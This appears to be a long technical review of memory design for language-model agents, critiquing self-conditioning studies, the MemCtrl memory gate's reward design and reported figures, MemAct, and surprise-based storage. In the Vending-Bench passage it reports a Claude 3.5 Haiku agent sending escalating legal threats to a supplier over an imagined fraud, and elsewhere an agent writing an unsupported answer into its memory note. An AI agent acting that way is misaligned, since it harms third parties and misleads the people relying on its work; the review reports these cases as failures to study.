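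*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls a model's copying of its own mistakes "self-conditioning" and studies it with a long series of simple lookups and additions. Gemma3 12B, another small open model, kept going for longer when it saw only its most recent turns, because it saw fewer of its past errors. This remedy suits the task unusually well, since nothing from the distant past matters. An agent searching a kitchen with the same restricted history would lose track of the cabinets it had opened earlier.

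*Pigeonholing* (2026) measured the copying more directly. When a conversation already contained wrong answers, more than 75% of the mistakes that seven open models made on science questions repeated one of those answers. The questions were multiple choice, so chance alone would have produced many repeats, but the models also became more confident after seeing the wrong answers.

### Long runs and stronger models

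Most of these experiments used small models or short tasks. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on that family of models, describes Gemini 2.5 Pro playing Pokémon Blue for hundreds of hours. The model can read more than a million tokens, but once the context grew well beyond 100,000, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. Google calls the observation "anecdotal" and reports no comparison run.

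The Pokémon agent's program replaced its recent actions with a summary every 100 turns and compressed the summaries again every 1,000, so the agent did not strictly have a full history. It still got stuck on its own mistakes. At several points it set out to find an item called tea, which exists only in a later remake of the game, and spent many hours searching. Google says such errors persist because of "context poisoning", where false statements get into the agent's goals and summaries and take a long time to undo. A selective memory can apparently preserve a mistake as well as a full history can, and a summary may make the mistake more prominent by removing the text around it.

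*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests how well an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for up to 2,000 messages. The agent orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee. It normally sees the latest 30,000 tokens of its history and can save notes elsewhere. In tests of the small model GPT-4o mini with 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, the agents with more memory did worse. This fits the idea that long histories do harm, but the result comes from one weak model and five runs per setting. At 30,000 tokens, only two of the five runs increased the business's net worth, so one lucky run could change the ranking.

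Backlund and Petersson then checked whether the growing history explained why agents stopped selling anything. Across nine models, the day sales stopped barely correlated with the day the memory filled up (a correlation of 0.167). Claude 3.5 Sonnet's memory was full after 51 days on average, and its sales stopped after 102. They conclude that growing length can't be the only cause. It could still be one of several, because a full memory stays full and may raise the risk of a breakdown on every later day.

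The breakdowns usually started with a false belief. An agent assumed its goods had arrived on the expected delivery date, tried to stock the machine, got an error, and then tried to solve a problem that didn't exist. One Claude 3.5 Haiku agent, convinced that a supplier had cheated it, sent daily legal threats with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. The mistakes recorded in the history seem a more likely cause than its length, but no experiment tested this by removing them.

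The harm from length seems to shrink as models become more capable. With 30,000 blank tokens in the prompt, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 lost at most seven points on any of Du and colleagues' four tasks, while Llama lost 48 on one of them. A Claude model lost 67.6 points on the multiple-choice questions but no more than six on the other tasks, so the large drop may be due to how it handled that particular prompt. In *LOCA-bench* (2026), which varies how much information an agent has to work through, the best closed and open models performed about equally at 8,000 tokens. A gap appeared at around 32,000 tokens, and at greater lengths the closed models were two to three times as accurate.

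More recent agents can gain from a longer history. *EdgeBench* (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 42 long tasks with a context window of either 200,000 or one million tokens. Both versions could keep notes in files. The version with the larger window led by 5.8 points after two hours and by 4.4 after twelve, so the benefits of the extra text outweighed any harm. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested the prediction that limiting the context would slow the decline of agents in long tasks, and found that the limit made the agents perform worse. The study attributes the decline to the number of steps instead. But a limit also removes information, so the worse result doesn't prove that the length was harmless.

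*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarises earlier tests of self-conditioning, the tendency of a model to make more mistakes when its history contains its own earlier ones. In Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, the effect did not weaken as the models got bigger, but it disappeared when they reasoned before answering. Reasoning may therefore matter more than size. Even so, two 2026 models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, scored higher on average in Li and colleagues' conversations when the program removed their earlier replies.

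Wang and colleagues also report that GPT-5.1 completed 80.5% of error-free ALFWorld episodes and 33.3% of those with at least one error. This gap is wider than Qwen3-8B's, but it is a correlation with all the problems described above, and only 9.4% of GPT-5.1's episodes contained an error. The controlled insertions and deletions used Qwen3-8B, so the effect of a recorded error on a frontier agent remains unknown.

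### When the agent needs its failures

A failed action also gives the agent information. If an agent tries to clean an apple at the countertop and reads "Nothing happens", it can infer that it should go to the sink. Deleting each failure from memory immediately returns the prompt to what it was before the attempt. If the environment hasn't changed and the model always picks its most probable action, it will repeat the attempt until it reaches the step limit.

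Wang and colleagues avoided this problem because they deleted failed turns only once, and any later failure stayed in the history. Their gains therefore don't show that a memory should delete failures continually. A safer rule would replace the failed turns with a short note of what the agent tried. Forgetting successful but fruitless actions carries the same risk. The *RLiD* agent with a two-step history, for example, kept returning to receptacles it had already searched, and *MemArbiter* counts such repeated actions under several kinds of memory.

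Strong models also do worse when a record disappears. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models run a simulated start-up for a year, over hundreds of turns. The program cut off old history, and models could keep information from it only by writing it in a scratchpad. Scratchpad use was the strongest predictor of success. This is another correlation, since better models may simply take more notes. But it is hard to see why notes would go with success if the lost history had been mostly a burden.

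Some agents fail because they pay too little attention to their history. *STAPO* (Qi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes an ALFWorld episode in which a small trained model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, had to look at a CD under a desk lamp. The model picked up a CD and then wandered off to a bed, although the task was still in its prompt. At step 34 it tried the command "look at cd 2" and got the reply "Nothing happens". At step 35 it repeated the command, although the failure was the most recent entry in its prompt.

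Qi and colleagues also cite the agent's return to a desk it had visited about a dozen steps earlier. That example is weaker because their prompt shows only the most recent observations, which may no longer have included the first visit. Truncation could have caused that error, but it can't explain the repeated command.

Their remedy is to train the model to rely more on its history, which is already short. At steps where the model is unusually uncertain or unusually sure, compared with other attempts in the same situation, the program calculates the model's action probabilities with the full prompt and again without the task and the history, then rewards the model for a large difference between the two. This raised success on ALFWorld from 86.7% to 92.2% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 90.8% to 96.9% for the 7-billion-parameter model. When the second calculation left out only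 the history, the smaller model reached 90.9%, so most of its gain did not depend on drawing attention to the task description.

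## How can an agent learn which observations to store?

To train a memory gate, a designer needs a way to tell whether it was right to keep or discard each observation. This is hard because an observation may matter only dozens of steps later, after the gate has made many other decisions. MemCtrl, the gate that Dorbala and Manocha built for simulated homes, learns from whether the agent's actions went well, a signal only loosely related to what the agent needs to remember.

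### How MemCtrl works

MemCtrl adds a gate to a small multimodal model, one that reads images as well as text. Dorbala and Manocha used Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma-3-12B, both weak performers on EmbodiedBench, and left their weights unchanged. Each step goes as follows:

1. The program selects stored records to show the model, c = F(C, I), where C is the memory and I is the instruction.
2. The model reads the current observation O_c, the instruction and the selected records, and chooses an action *a*.
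3. The model turns the observation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. A three-layer neural network, the gate, converts the embedding into *b*, which is 1 for "keep" and 0 for "discard".
4. If *b* is 1, the program adds the observation and the action to the memory.

The new memory C′ is therefore

C′ = C ∪ {(O_c, a)} if b = 1, and C′ = C otherwise.

This rule never changes or removes a record once it is in the memory, although the abstract describes a gate that can "retain, update, or discard" observations. If the agent stores a view of a closed fridge and later opens the fridge, the old view stays. Discarding an observation is also permanent, and it removes the action too, so an agent that discards its view of an empty cabinet loses the record that it went there.

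The formula for the gate includes the instruction and the selected records among its inputs. However, the description of the supervised training mentions only the image embedding and a short text description of the scene. A gate that didn't receive the instruction would have to treat a mug the same way whether or not the task involved one.

Training the gate takes little compute because the large model stays frozen, and Dorbala and Manocha ran everything on one type of workstation graphics card. The gate would probably need retraining to work with another model, although they describe it as transferable between models. Its first layer has to match the size of the model's embeddings, and they trained it on embeddings from the model it would be used with.

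### Three ways to get a decision

The simplest variant uses a yes-or-no prompt to the model, rather than a gate, to decide whether to store the current observation.

The supervised variant learns from episodes played by GPT-4o, a much stronger model. Each observation gets the label "keep" if GPT-4o's action at that step was valid or if the episode succeeded:

| | Episode succeeded | Episode failed |
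|---|---|---|
| Valid action | Keep | Keep |
| Invalid action | Keep | Discard |

The gate then learns to predict the label *y* by minimising the usual loss for yes-or-no classifiers,

L = −[y log p̂ + (1 − y) log(1 − p̂)],

where p̂ is the gate's estimated probability of "keep". (Dorbala and Manocha print the formula without the minus sign, presumably by mistake, since minimising that version would teach the gate to be wrong.)

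Every observation from a successful episode is labeled as worth keeping, even an empty drawer, and GPT-4o succeeds in more than half of its episodes. An observation is labeled "discard" only if the episode failed and the action was invalid, so that label must be fairly rare. Dorbala and Manocha balanced the two labels before training, which makes the gate discard more often than it would if trained on the original mix. The share of observations that the trained gate keeps therefore depends partly on this balancing and is weak evidence of how many the agent needs.

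The third variant uses reinforcement learning. The agent acts in the simulator, the gate samples "keep" or "discard" at each step, and the reward is

R = r + 1[a is valid],

where *r* is 1 at the step that completes the task and 0 at all others, and the second term is 1 for a valid action and 0 for an invalid one. Dorbala and Manocha write that they train the part of the model that chooses actions in the same way, although their printed algorithm updates only the gate. A reward for valid actions is an obvious way to train the choice of actions. It is a much less direct way to train a memory.

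### One update by hand

Dorbala and Manocha train the gate with REINFORCE, a family of learning rules set out by Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. For a unit that outputs 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, each weight changes by

Δw = α (G − β)(y − p) x.

Here α is the learning rate, G is the reward, β is an optional baseline such as the average reward so far, *y* is the decision that the unit sampled, and *x* is the input attached to the weight. For episodes with many steps, the episodic version uses one reward for the whole episode and sums the terms for every step.

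Suppose the gate gives a 0.6 probability of keeping an observation, and samples "keep". The episode lasts ten steps, eight of the actions are valid, and the agent completes the task, so the rewards add up to 9. To keep the arithmetic short, let the learning rate be 0.1 and change only one weight, with an input of 1. Without a baseline, the change is

0.1 × 9 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.36.

The gate converts a score *s* into a probability of keeping an observation, p = 1/(1 + e^−s). A probability of 0.6 corresponds to a score of 0.405. The update raises the score to 0.765, which raises the probability of keeping a similar observation to 0.68.

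If the gate had sampled "discard" in the same episode, the change would have been 0.1 × 9 × (0 − 0.6) = −0.54, and the probability of keeping would have fallen to 0.47. Either way, the gate becomes more likely to repeat its choice. The calculation doesn't consider the observation's contents or whether the agent ever needed it. If the gate kept both a view of the agent picking up the apple and a blurred view of the ceiling in one successful episode, the update would reinforce both decisions.

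Failed episodes have almost the same effect, because the reward is never negative. The next table compares the successful episode with a failed one that also had eight valid actions, and shows the effect of a baseline of 8.5, halfway between their rewards.

| Episode | Baseline | Probability of keeping after "keep" | Probability of keeping after "discard" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, reward 9 | None | 0.68 | 0.47 |
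| Failure, reward 8 | None | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Success, reward 9 | 8.5 | 0.605 | 0.593 |
| Failure, reward 8 | 8.5 | 0.595 | 0.607 |

With the baseline, success makes the sampled decision more likely and failure makes it less likely. Dorbala and Manocha do not mention using a baseline. *CSC421/2516 Lecture 20*, Grosse and Ba's slides for a University of Toronto course, gives a simpler example of the same problem. If the reward is 10 for a wrong answer and 11 for a right one, REINFORCE without a baseline makes both more likely.

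Learning is still possible, but noise makes it slow. If a decision has no effect on the reward, its updates cancel out over many episodes. The gate samples "keep" 60% of the time and gains 0.36, and samples "discard" 40% of the time and loses 0.54, which averages to zero. Williams proved that the average update never points away from higher expected reward, with or without a baseline. But suppose that storing one kind of observation raises the chance of success from 50% to 60%, a large effect for a single memory. Even if success were the only reward, it would take about 400 episodes containing that decision for the difference to reach two standard errors.

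A baseline reduces the noise between episodes but treats all the decisions within an episode alike. Grosse and Ba say that REINFORCE "doesn't do credit assignment", meaning that it doesn't identify which actions contributed to the result.

### What MemCtrl's rewards leave out

The gate decides whether to store an observation after the model has chosen its action, so the decision can affect only later actions, not whether that action is valid. Dorbala and Manocha refer to a "cumulative reward", but their printed algorithm calculates the reward and updates the gate after every step. If each update used only the reward earned up to that point, the gate would on average learn nothing about memory, because that reward would exclude the later actions its decision can affect.

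Adding up rewards over the whole episode creates a different problem, because each valid action earns as much as completing the task. An agent that completes the task in ten valid steps earns 11, while one that fails after using all 30 allowed steps, 25 of them valid, earns 25. Subtracting a baseline doesn't fix this, because the failed episode still scores higher than the successful one.

Both trained variants favour moments when the agent did something valid, but the agent often needs to remember other moments. If it tries to pick up a spoon from a table that has none and later fails the task, the supervised label for that view of the table is "discard", although remembering the view could stop the agent from looking there again. Walking to an irrelevant sofa is valid, so it counts in favour of the gate's decision to store or discard that view.

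An action can also be invalid for reasons unrelated to memory. EmbodiedBench requires the model to give each action's number as well as its name, and Qwen sometimes wrote "pick up the hammer" with the wrong number. Dorbala and Manocha changed the program to identify actions by name, and considerably more actions were then valid.

They acknowledge that their rewards are "not directly related to keeping or discarding memory". They explain that a direct reward is hard to design because the value of an observation depends on the task. A view of a white wall is useless to an agent that has to pick up objects, but necessary if someone later asks about the room. They expect a gate with enough training data to learn which kinds of tasks people set and what each kind requires. That might work for a robot that does similar chores every day, provided the gate receives the instruction, but the gate would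 have to guess what to store for an unfamiliar task.

### What the gate dropped

Dorbala and Manocha show three sequences in which the gate discards images that look redundant. In the first, the agent looks around a room and the gate drops views from odd angles. In the second, the agent makes several invalid moves before placing a phone on a bed, and the gate drops images from around those moves. In the third, the agent starts to repeat itself and the gate begins to filter out the repeated scenes.

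They attribute the second result to a "negative dense reward on invalid actions", but the printed formula gives invalid actions a reward of zero. Without a baseline, a reward of zero produces no update, so it can't teach the gate to discard anything. Subtracting a baseline would turn the zero into a penalty. The gate may also have learned to drop these images for another reason, such as their similarity to one another.

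The gate sometimes dropped very little. In a long EB-Habitat task, the agent had to move all the plates to the right-hand counter, and none of the four agents that Dorbala and Manocha compared managed it:

- GPT-4o, without memory, stopped after one plate.
- Qwen with a full history chose to go to the refrigerator, which had no part in the task.
- Qwen with the reinforcement-learning gate moved one plate, then carried apples and wrenches to the counter until it ran out of steps. The gate discarded most of the images from these detours.
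- Qwen with the supervised gate moved a plate to the counter, went back to the sink, and repeated the trip over and over with the same plate. The gate kept almost every observation.

Dorbala and Manocha describe the supervised gate as too conservative in this case. Picking up a plate and putting it down are valid actions, so each trip resembled the training examples labeled "keep". The gate discarded much more elsewhere, keeping only about a quarter of observations in a sample of EB-Habitat episodes. The gate also wasn't the only problem, since the agent had a nearly complete record of its trips and still didn't notice that it was moving the same plate.

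These few chosen examples show only that the discarded images look unimportant to a person. To find out whether the images mattered, the researchers would have to put them back and see whether the agent acted differently.

### Deleting and rewriting as actions

MemAct avoids the permanence of MemCtrl's decisions by letting the model revise its memory later. Zhang, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory as Action*, gave every record in the history an identification number and added a "Prune&Write" action to the model's usual ones. To use it, the model lists the records to delete and writes a note to replace them. The new history is

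H′ = {records in H that are not on the list} + the note.

The note also becomes a numbered record, so the model can delete it later. Because the model doesn't have to filter observations as they arrive, it can delete search results after it has finished with a question. This gives MemAct a clear advantage over MemCtrl, though it still can't recover anything it deletes.

Without training, even strong models used the edit action poorly. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 ignored it, used it repeatedly, or lost track of the task afterwards. Zhang and colleagues therefore collected examples from DeepSeek-V3.1 while prompting it to consider an edit once its history passed 8,000 tokens and requiring one after 16,000. They kept 930 examples that ended in a correct answer, removed the added prompts, and trained smaller models to imitate the examples.

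Reinforcement learning came next, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −0.1 for exceeding a limit (20,000 tokens of context or 40 steps), and 0 for any other result. Each edit changes the text the model reads from then on, so the training program cuts the episode at every edit and trains the model on each segment with the history it had at that point. Without these cuts, the program would train the model as if it had made later decisions while reading text it had already deleted.

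The program compares five attempts at the same question and gives each attempt an advantage:

A = (R − mean of the five rewards) / their standard deviation.

If two attempts earn a reward of 1 and three earn 0, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so each successful attempt gets an advantage of +1.22 and each failed one gets −0.82. The mean serves as a baseline, which MemCtrl apparently lacks. But every segment of an attempt gets the same advantage, so an edit that deleted something useful still gets +1.22 if the model recovered and answered correctly. *Agentic Memory* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) also copies the final advantage to every earlier step when training a model that can store, update, delete, retrieve, summarise and filter memories.

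Zhang and colleagues tested MemAct on sets of two to eight questions that the model had to research and answer together.

| Model and memory | Average accuracy | Accuracy on sets of eight | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, full history | 53.1% | 48.9% | 167,000 |
| 14-billion-parameter model, trained without memory edits | 51.4% | 39.3% | 193,000 |
| Same base model with MemAct | 59.1% | 54.3% | 82,000 |
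| MemAct with an edit every five turns | 58.2% | 51.6% | 70,000 |

The second and third rows are the fairest comparison, because the two models had the same starting point and similar training. The ability to edit raised accuracy by 7.7 points and cut token use by more than half. On single questions, which need less history, the difference was only 0.2 points.

Learning when to edit contributed little. A fixed schedule of one edit every five turns scored within a point of the learned timing on average, used fewer tokens, and did slightly better on sets of two. The learned timing led by 2.7 points on sets of eight. Most of the benefit seems to come from replacing old search results with notes, regardless of timing.

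The notes can also introduce mistakes. In one example, the model had to name an American singer born in 1956 who had recorded a particular song. Its searches found only singers born in 1954 and 1955. It then wrote in its note, without evidence, that the answer must be Toni Braxton, and deleted seven records of its searches. Its final answer was wrong. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a reward at the end makes it hard to tell which edits helped or hurt, and that the model may delete something it later needs. They tested MemAct only on search and question answering, where lost information is easier to recover than in a simulated home.

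### Comparing the same moment with and without a memory

A better signal would measure how much a memory changes the result. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) defines the usefulness of a memory *m* for a later task *t* as

U(m, t) = reward with *m* − reward without *m*,

with the surrounding text, the memory's position in the prompt and the random seed all unchanged. Adding any text can alter a model's answer, so the study also measures the difference on matched control tasks and subtracts it. The definition fits the white wall well: the same view can be worth nothing for one task and a great deal for another. But the program that writes the memory never sees the later task, so even a perfect measurement of usefulness afterwards would leave it with a prediction to make.

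Tang, Liu and Sarabi (2026), in *Learning What to Remember*, turned this kind of comparison into a training signal. Their model reads a long document in pieces and rewrites a short memory after each piece. A second, fixed model then uses the memory to extract information. Let F(t, j) be how well the second model does on piece *j* with the memory from step *t*. The credit for the rewrite at step *t* is

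[F(t, t) − F(t−1, t)] + [F(t, t+1) − F(t−1, t+1)] + … + [F(t, N) − F(t−1, N)],

where N is the last piece. Each bracket compares the memory just before and just after the rewrite on the same piece of text. A fact that is useless now but needed ten pieces later adds nothing to the early brackets and something to a later one. Information that was already in the memory cancels out, so a rewrite gets no credit for what earlier rewrites stored.

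On scientific papers, the trained memory raised the score for grouping mentions of the same entity from 40.0 without memory to 51.3, and the score for finding relations between entities from 18.0 to 26.5. Before training, the memory had scored slightly below having none. Training also shrank it from an average of 202 tokens to 43. Tang and colleagues then replaced the training signal with three simpler ones: the final score alone, the ordinary sum of later scores, and the before-and-after difference on the current piece only. None of them consistently beat having no memory, which is good evidence that the choice of signal matters. The last one failed even though it compared the two memories directly. MemCtrl's reward for a valid action also covers only the immediate result, and it doesn't compare memories.

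Two other methods evaluate an agent's memory decisions separately from its other decisions. An agent can fail because a search tool returned false evidence or because its memory dropped a true fact, and a reward at the end penalizes the memory in both cases. *HiMPO* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how probable the correct answer is with the old memory and with the new one, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. On a set of research questions, this improved exact-match accuracy by 2.2 points over an earlier method for training memory. The method requires a known correct answer, whereas a household task can have many correct sequences of actions.

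*Memory-R2* (Yan, Bahloul et al., 2026) addresses a flaw in comparing whole attempts, as MemAct does. Once two attempts have stored different things, they face different problems, so a good later decision may score badly because of a poor earlier one. Memory-R2 restarts several attempts from the same saved memory and compares those.

Simulated homes are well suited to such tests because a program can replay an episode to any point, then continue once with an observation in memory and once without it. However, trying the opposite decision at each step of a 30-step episode would take up to 435 extra steps, about 15 times the original, and a single continuation per decision would still give noisy results. Dorbala and Manocha did not try this approach. *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026), which trains a memory on ALFWorld and other tasks, credits each act of maintenance only with the reward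 from the current task, so a memory that first proves useful in the next task gets no credit for it.

### Storing what was unexpected

An agent can also choose what to store without using rewards. Dorbala and Manocha suggest that future gates could be trained to recognise how interesting an observation is. *Worth Remembering* (Gorlo, Wise and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method for a robot, which stores moments that a predictive model failed to predict.

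A pretrained video model, V-JEPA-2, converts the latest 64 frames into a list of 1,024 numbers, which changes as each new frame arrives. The program keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ for each number over the previous 64 lists, and calculates how far the new list *z* departs from them:

surprise = average over the 1,024 numbers of |z − μ| / σ.

A score of 2 means the numbers are on average two standard deviations from their recent values. The program stores a moment when the score reaches a local peak above a threshold. The threshold is the median score plus about 1.5 times the scores' median distance from that median. The program saves eight frames around the peak, with the time and the robot's position. Using V-JEPA-2 instead of raw pixels matters because rustling leaves constantly change the pixels but aren't worth remembering.

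Gorlo and colleagues tested the method on questions about seven long robot recordings. All versions in the table had the same map of objects and places, and those that stored moments had the same storage budget.

| Stored moments | Questions answered correctly | Average error in position | Average error in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.1% | 41.8 m | 1.79 min |
| At regular intervals | 76.1% | 40.3 m | 1.94 min |
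| At random | 76.1% | 41.3 m | 1.97 min |
| At peaks of surprise | 79.6% | 36.6 m | 1.51 min |

Storing any moments at all accounts for 5.0 of the 8.5 points gained in accuracy, and choosing them by surprise accounts for the other 3.5. The choice mattered more for questions about time, where storing moments at random or at regular intervals led to worse answers than storing none. The surprise method kept 1.7% of frames and increased token use by 13%. In one example, it stored the moment when someone opened a door for the robot, so the system could later answer a question about the colour of that person's hat.

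Surprise is a reasonable guide to what people will ask, because they often ask about unusual events, but it is a poorer guide to what a chore requires. The method would drop a predictable sight, such as a white wall at the end of a white corridor, whatever the task. Even when the task is to find an apple, an apple on a kitchen counter may be no more surprising than the bread next to it. The method also works less well when the important moments depend on specialist knowledge. It found the boundaries between events in everyday videos better than supervised methods did, but it was worse than several of them on Olympic sports, where a boundary might be the change from running to jumping.

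Surprise is also a poor criterion for some repeated events, because the program compares each moment only with the recent past and so stores something unusual each time it reappears. The calculation also needs continuous video. It uses windows of 64 frames, while an agent in EB-Habitat gets one image per action and has to stop after 30 steps.

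## Did the learned memory gate beat a full history?

The learned gate beat a full history in the one direct test that Dorbala and Manocha published. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the weaker of their two small models, completed 14.2% of EB-ALFRED tasks with the reinforcement-learning gate and 7.8% with a full history. On EB-Habitat, it completed 22.2% with the gate and 8.8% with a full history. But we can't tell from this test whether the gate won by choosing the right observations or just by storing fewer of them, and its scores fell when the researchers ran it again.

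### The direct comparison

The table gives the success rate, in percent, on each subset of 50 tasks. The averages are recalculated from the five subsets.

| Subset | ALFRED, no memory | ALFRED, full history | ALFRED, gate | Habitat, no memory | Habitat, full history | Habitat, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10 | 8 | 10 | 32 | 28 | 37 |
| Common Sense | 8 | 7 | 13 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Complex Instruction | 6 | 18 | 21 | 26 | 8 | 37 |
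| Spatial Awareness | 0 | 1 | 3 | 14 | 8 | 16 |
| Long Horizon | 2 | 5 | 24 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Average | 5.2 | 7.8 | 14.2 | 15.2 | 8.8 | 22.2 |

The gate beat the full history on all ten subsets. About 70% of its lead in each environment comes from the Complex and Long subsets. On EB-ALFRED, the biggest gap by far is on Long tasks, where the gate scored 24% and the full history 5%. On EB-Habitat, the biggest gap is on Complex tasks, where the gate scored 37% and the full history 8%.

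Dorbala and Manocha give no confidence intervals. If each average came from one run of 250 tasks, the 95% margin of error on the gate's lead would be about 5.5 points on EB-ALFRED and 6.2 on EB-Habitat. The 13.4-point lead on EB-Habitat is well outside that margin, but the 6.4-point lead on EB-ALFRED is only just outside it. Some scores are odd-numbered percentages, which a single run of 50 tasks can't produce, so the researchers probably averaged several runs, but they don't say how many.

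They also measured how much each agent stored and how often it chose an action that the simulator rejected.

| Memory | Share stored, ALFRED | Share stored, Habitat | Invalid actions per episode, ALFRED | Invalid actions per episode, Habitat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | n/a | 3.50 | 3.00 |
| Full history | 100% | 100% | 3.10 | 2.12 |
| Reinforcement-learning gate | 39.4% | 27.6% | 2.22 | 1.36 |
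| Supervised gate | 38.7% | 26.4% | 2.10 | 1.02 |

With a full history, the EB-Habitat agent made fewer invalid actions than with no memory but completed fewer tasks, so invalid actions don't explain its poor score. It more likely chose valid actions that got it no closer to the goal, such as its trip to the refrigerator in the plate-moving task. These counts are rough because an agent that stops early has less time to make mistakes. They come from 20 randomly chosen episodes, probably per subset, since 20 episodes split evenly across five subsets couldn't produce averages such as 0.4 invalid actions.

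Dorbala and Manocha blame the full history's failures on too much context, but one of their examples doesn't fit that explanation. In a Base task, the agent had to carry a plate from the sink to the right-hand counter. The agent with a full history chose an invalid action after its first step, and the episode ended early. The agent had almost nothing to remember at that point, so it can't have been overloaded. The agent with the supervised gate failed in a similar way, while the one with the reinforcement-learning gate finished the task in fewer steps than GPT-4o.

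### Did a full history do worse than no memory?

Dorbala and Manocha give Qwen's averages without memory as 4.7% on EB-ALFRED and 14.3% on EB-Habitat. These don't match the five subset scores beside them because they include a sixth subset, Visual Appearance, on which Qwen scored 2% and 10%. Yang and colleagues report the same averages over all six subsets in the EmbodiedBench paper. Without Visual Appearance, the averages are 5.2% and 15.2%.

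Compared with these corrected figures, a full history scored 2.6 points higher on EB-ALFRED and 6.4 points lower on EB-Habitat. The gain is six or seven tasks out of 250 and could easily be due to chance. The loss is about 16 tasks, slightly more than chance would usually produce. The Complex subset had the largest gain and the largest loss, rising from 6% to 18% on EB-ALFRED and falling from 26% to 8% on EB-Habitat.

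However, the agents probably didn't run under the same conditions. All ten of Qwen's no-memory scores are identical to those in the EmbodiedBench paper, so Dorbala and Manocha apparently copied them. For their own runs, they changed the benchmark's software in two ways:

- They added rules to the prompt. One tells the model that a valid path always exists, and that it may have to go elsewhere if it can't see the object it needs.
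- They matched each action by its name instead of its number.

They write that matching by name improved performance, especially Qwen's. Qwen might therefore have scored more than 5.2% and 15.2% without any memory in the modified set-up, and some of the gate's apparent gain over no memory must come from these changes. The small benefit of a full history on EB-ALFRED could come entirely from the changes. If the full-history agent also ran in the modified set-up, which is a reasonable assumption, then the changes make the harm from a full history on EB-Habitat look smaller than it was, and the comparison between the gate and the full history is fair in this respect.

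The "no memory" agent in the benchmark still had EmbodiedBench's text record of past actions and feedback. Yang and colleagues found that removing the feedback lowered GPT-4o's success rate by 10% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 8% on the Base subset of EB-ALFRED. If Dorbala and Manocha left this record in the prompt, their agent could still read what it had done at a step whose image the gate had discarded. Discarding an image would then be much less risky than it appears from the gate's formula.

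### Gemma and the untrained version

The next table adds results for Gemma-3-12B, the stronger of the two models, and for the simplest variant of MemCtrl, which prompts the model itself to decide whether to store each observation. All figures are success rates averaged over the five subsets.

| Memory | Qwen, ALFRED | Qwen, Habitat | Gemma, ALFRED | Gemma, Habitat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 15.2% | 25.6% | 24.0% |
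| Full history | 7.8% | 8.8% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Asking the model | 10.6% | 21.4% | 28.0% | 31.2% |
| Supervised gate | 12.2% | 22.8% | 32.2% | 31.8% |
| Reinforcement-learning gate | 14.2% | 22.2% | 31.0% | 33.8% |

Three more of the printed averages don't match their subset scores: 9.6% for Qwen on EB-ALFRED when asking the model, 23.0% for Gemma on EB-Habitat without memory, and 27.8% for Gemma on EB-ALFRED with the reinforcement-learning gate. The last matters most because 27.8% would make the trained gate slightly worse than asking Gemma, but its subset scores average 31.0%. The printed average might still be right if the error is in one of the subset scores.

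Dorbala and Manocha didn't report a full-history run for Gemma, so their evidence against full histories comes from one model. Without memory, Gemma succeeded about five times as often as Qwen on EB-ALFRED, and a more capable model may cope better with a long history. This omission is common. *MemDelta* (2026), a study of how researchers evaluate agent memory, finds that they compare most memory systems mainly with using no memory.

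Asking the model requires no training, yet it achieved much of the best gate's gain over no memory. On EB-Habitat, it achieved 82% of that gain for Qwen and 73% for Gemma. On EB-ALFRED, it achieved 60% and 36%. Some of the gain may again come from the changes to the prompt and action matching, which all the memory variants presumably shared.

The untrained variant is therefore the better baseline for judging what training adds. The trained gates scored 0.6 to 4.2 points higher than it did, and with 250 tasks per environment, differences this small could be chance. Dorbala and Manocha don't report how many observations the untrained variant kept, but it presumably dropped a good number, since it beat the full history by 2.8 points on EB-ALFRED and 12.6 on EB-Habitat.

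### Errors in the headline figures

Dorbala and Manocha's abstract reports an average improvement of "around 16%", which their tables don't support. Using the printed averages, the better of the two trained gates gained 6.6 to 10.8 percentage points over no memory, depending on the model and environment. Using the corrected averages, it gained 6.6 to 9.8. The tables don't support 16% as a relative improvement either, because the corrected gains are 26% to 173% of the no-memory scores. The abstract also claims improvements of more than 20% on some subsets, which is correct in percentage points. On the Long subset of EB-ALFRED, Qwen gained 22 points with one gate and 24 with the other.

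The paper's measure of storage is printed the wrong way round. Dorbala and Manocha define memory efficiency as

E = 1 − (observations kept / steps taken),

which is 0 for an agent that keeps everything. Their table lists the full history at 100 and the reinforcement-learning gate at 39.42 and 27.56, so it must show the percentage kept. By the formula, the gate's efficiency was about 61% on EB-ALFRED and 72% on EB-Habitat.

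They then combine success and storage into one score. If S is the success rate in an environment and *k* is the share of observations kept, the score is the average of S(1 − k) over the two environments. For the reinforcement-learning gate, this gives

(14.2 × 0.6058 + 22.2 × 0.7244) / 2 = 12.34.

Dorbala and Manocha rank the supervised gate first, with a score of 12.13 against a printed 10.95 for the other gate. Their own formula also gives the supervised gate 12.13 but puts it second, and the difference of 0.2 is too small to favour either gate.

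The score also can't be used to compare a gate with a full history, because an agent that keeps everything gets zero even if it completes every task. An agent that stores nothing gets its plain success rate, which for Qwen averages 10.2, not far below the gates' scores.

### Fewer observations or better ones?

A gate that keeps 39% of observations both shortens the model's memory and changes which images it contains. To separate the two effects, the researchers would need to test an agent that drops observations at random at the same rate. If that agent scored 14% on EB-ALFRED, the shorter memory would explain the whole gain, and random dropping could replace the gate. If it scored 8%, the choice of observations would explain the gain.

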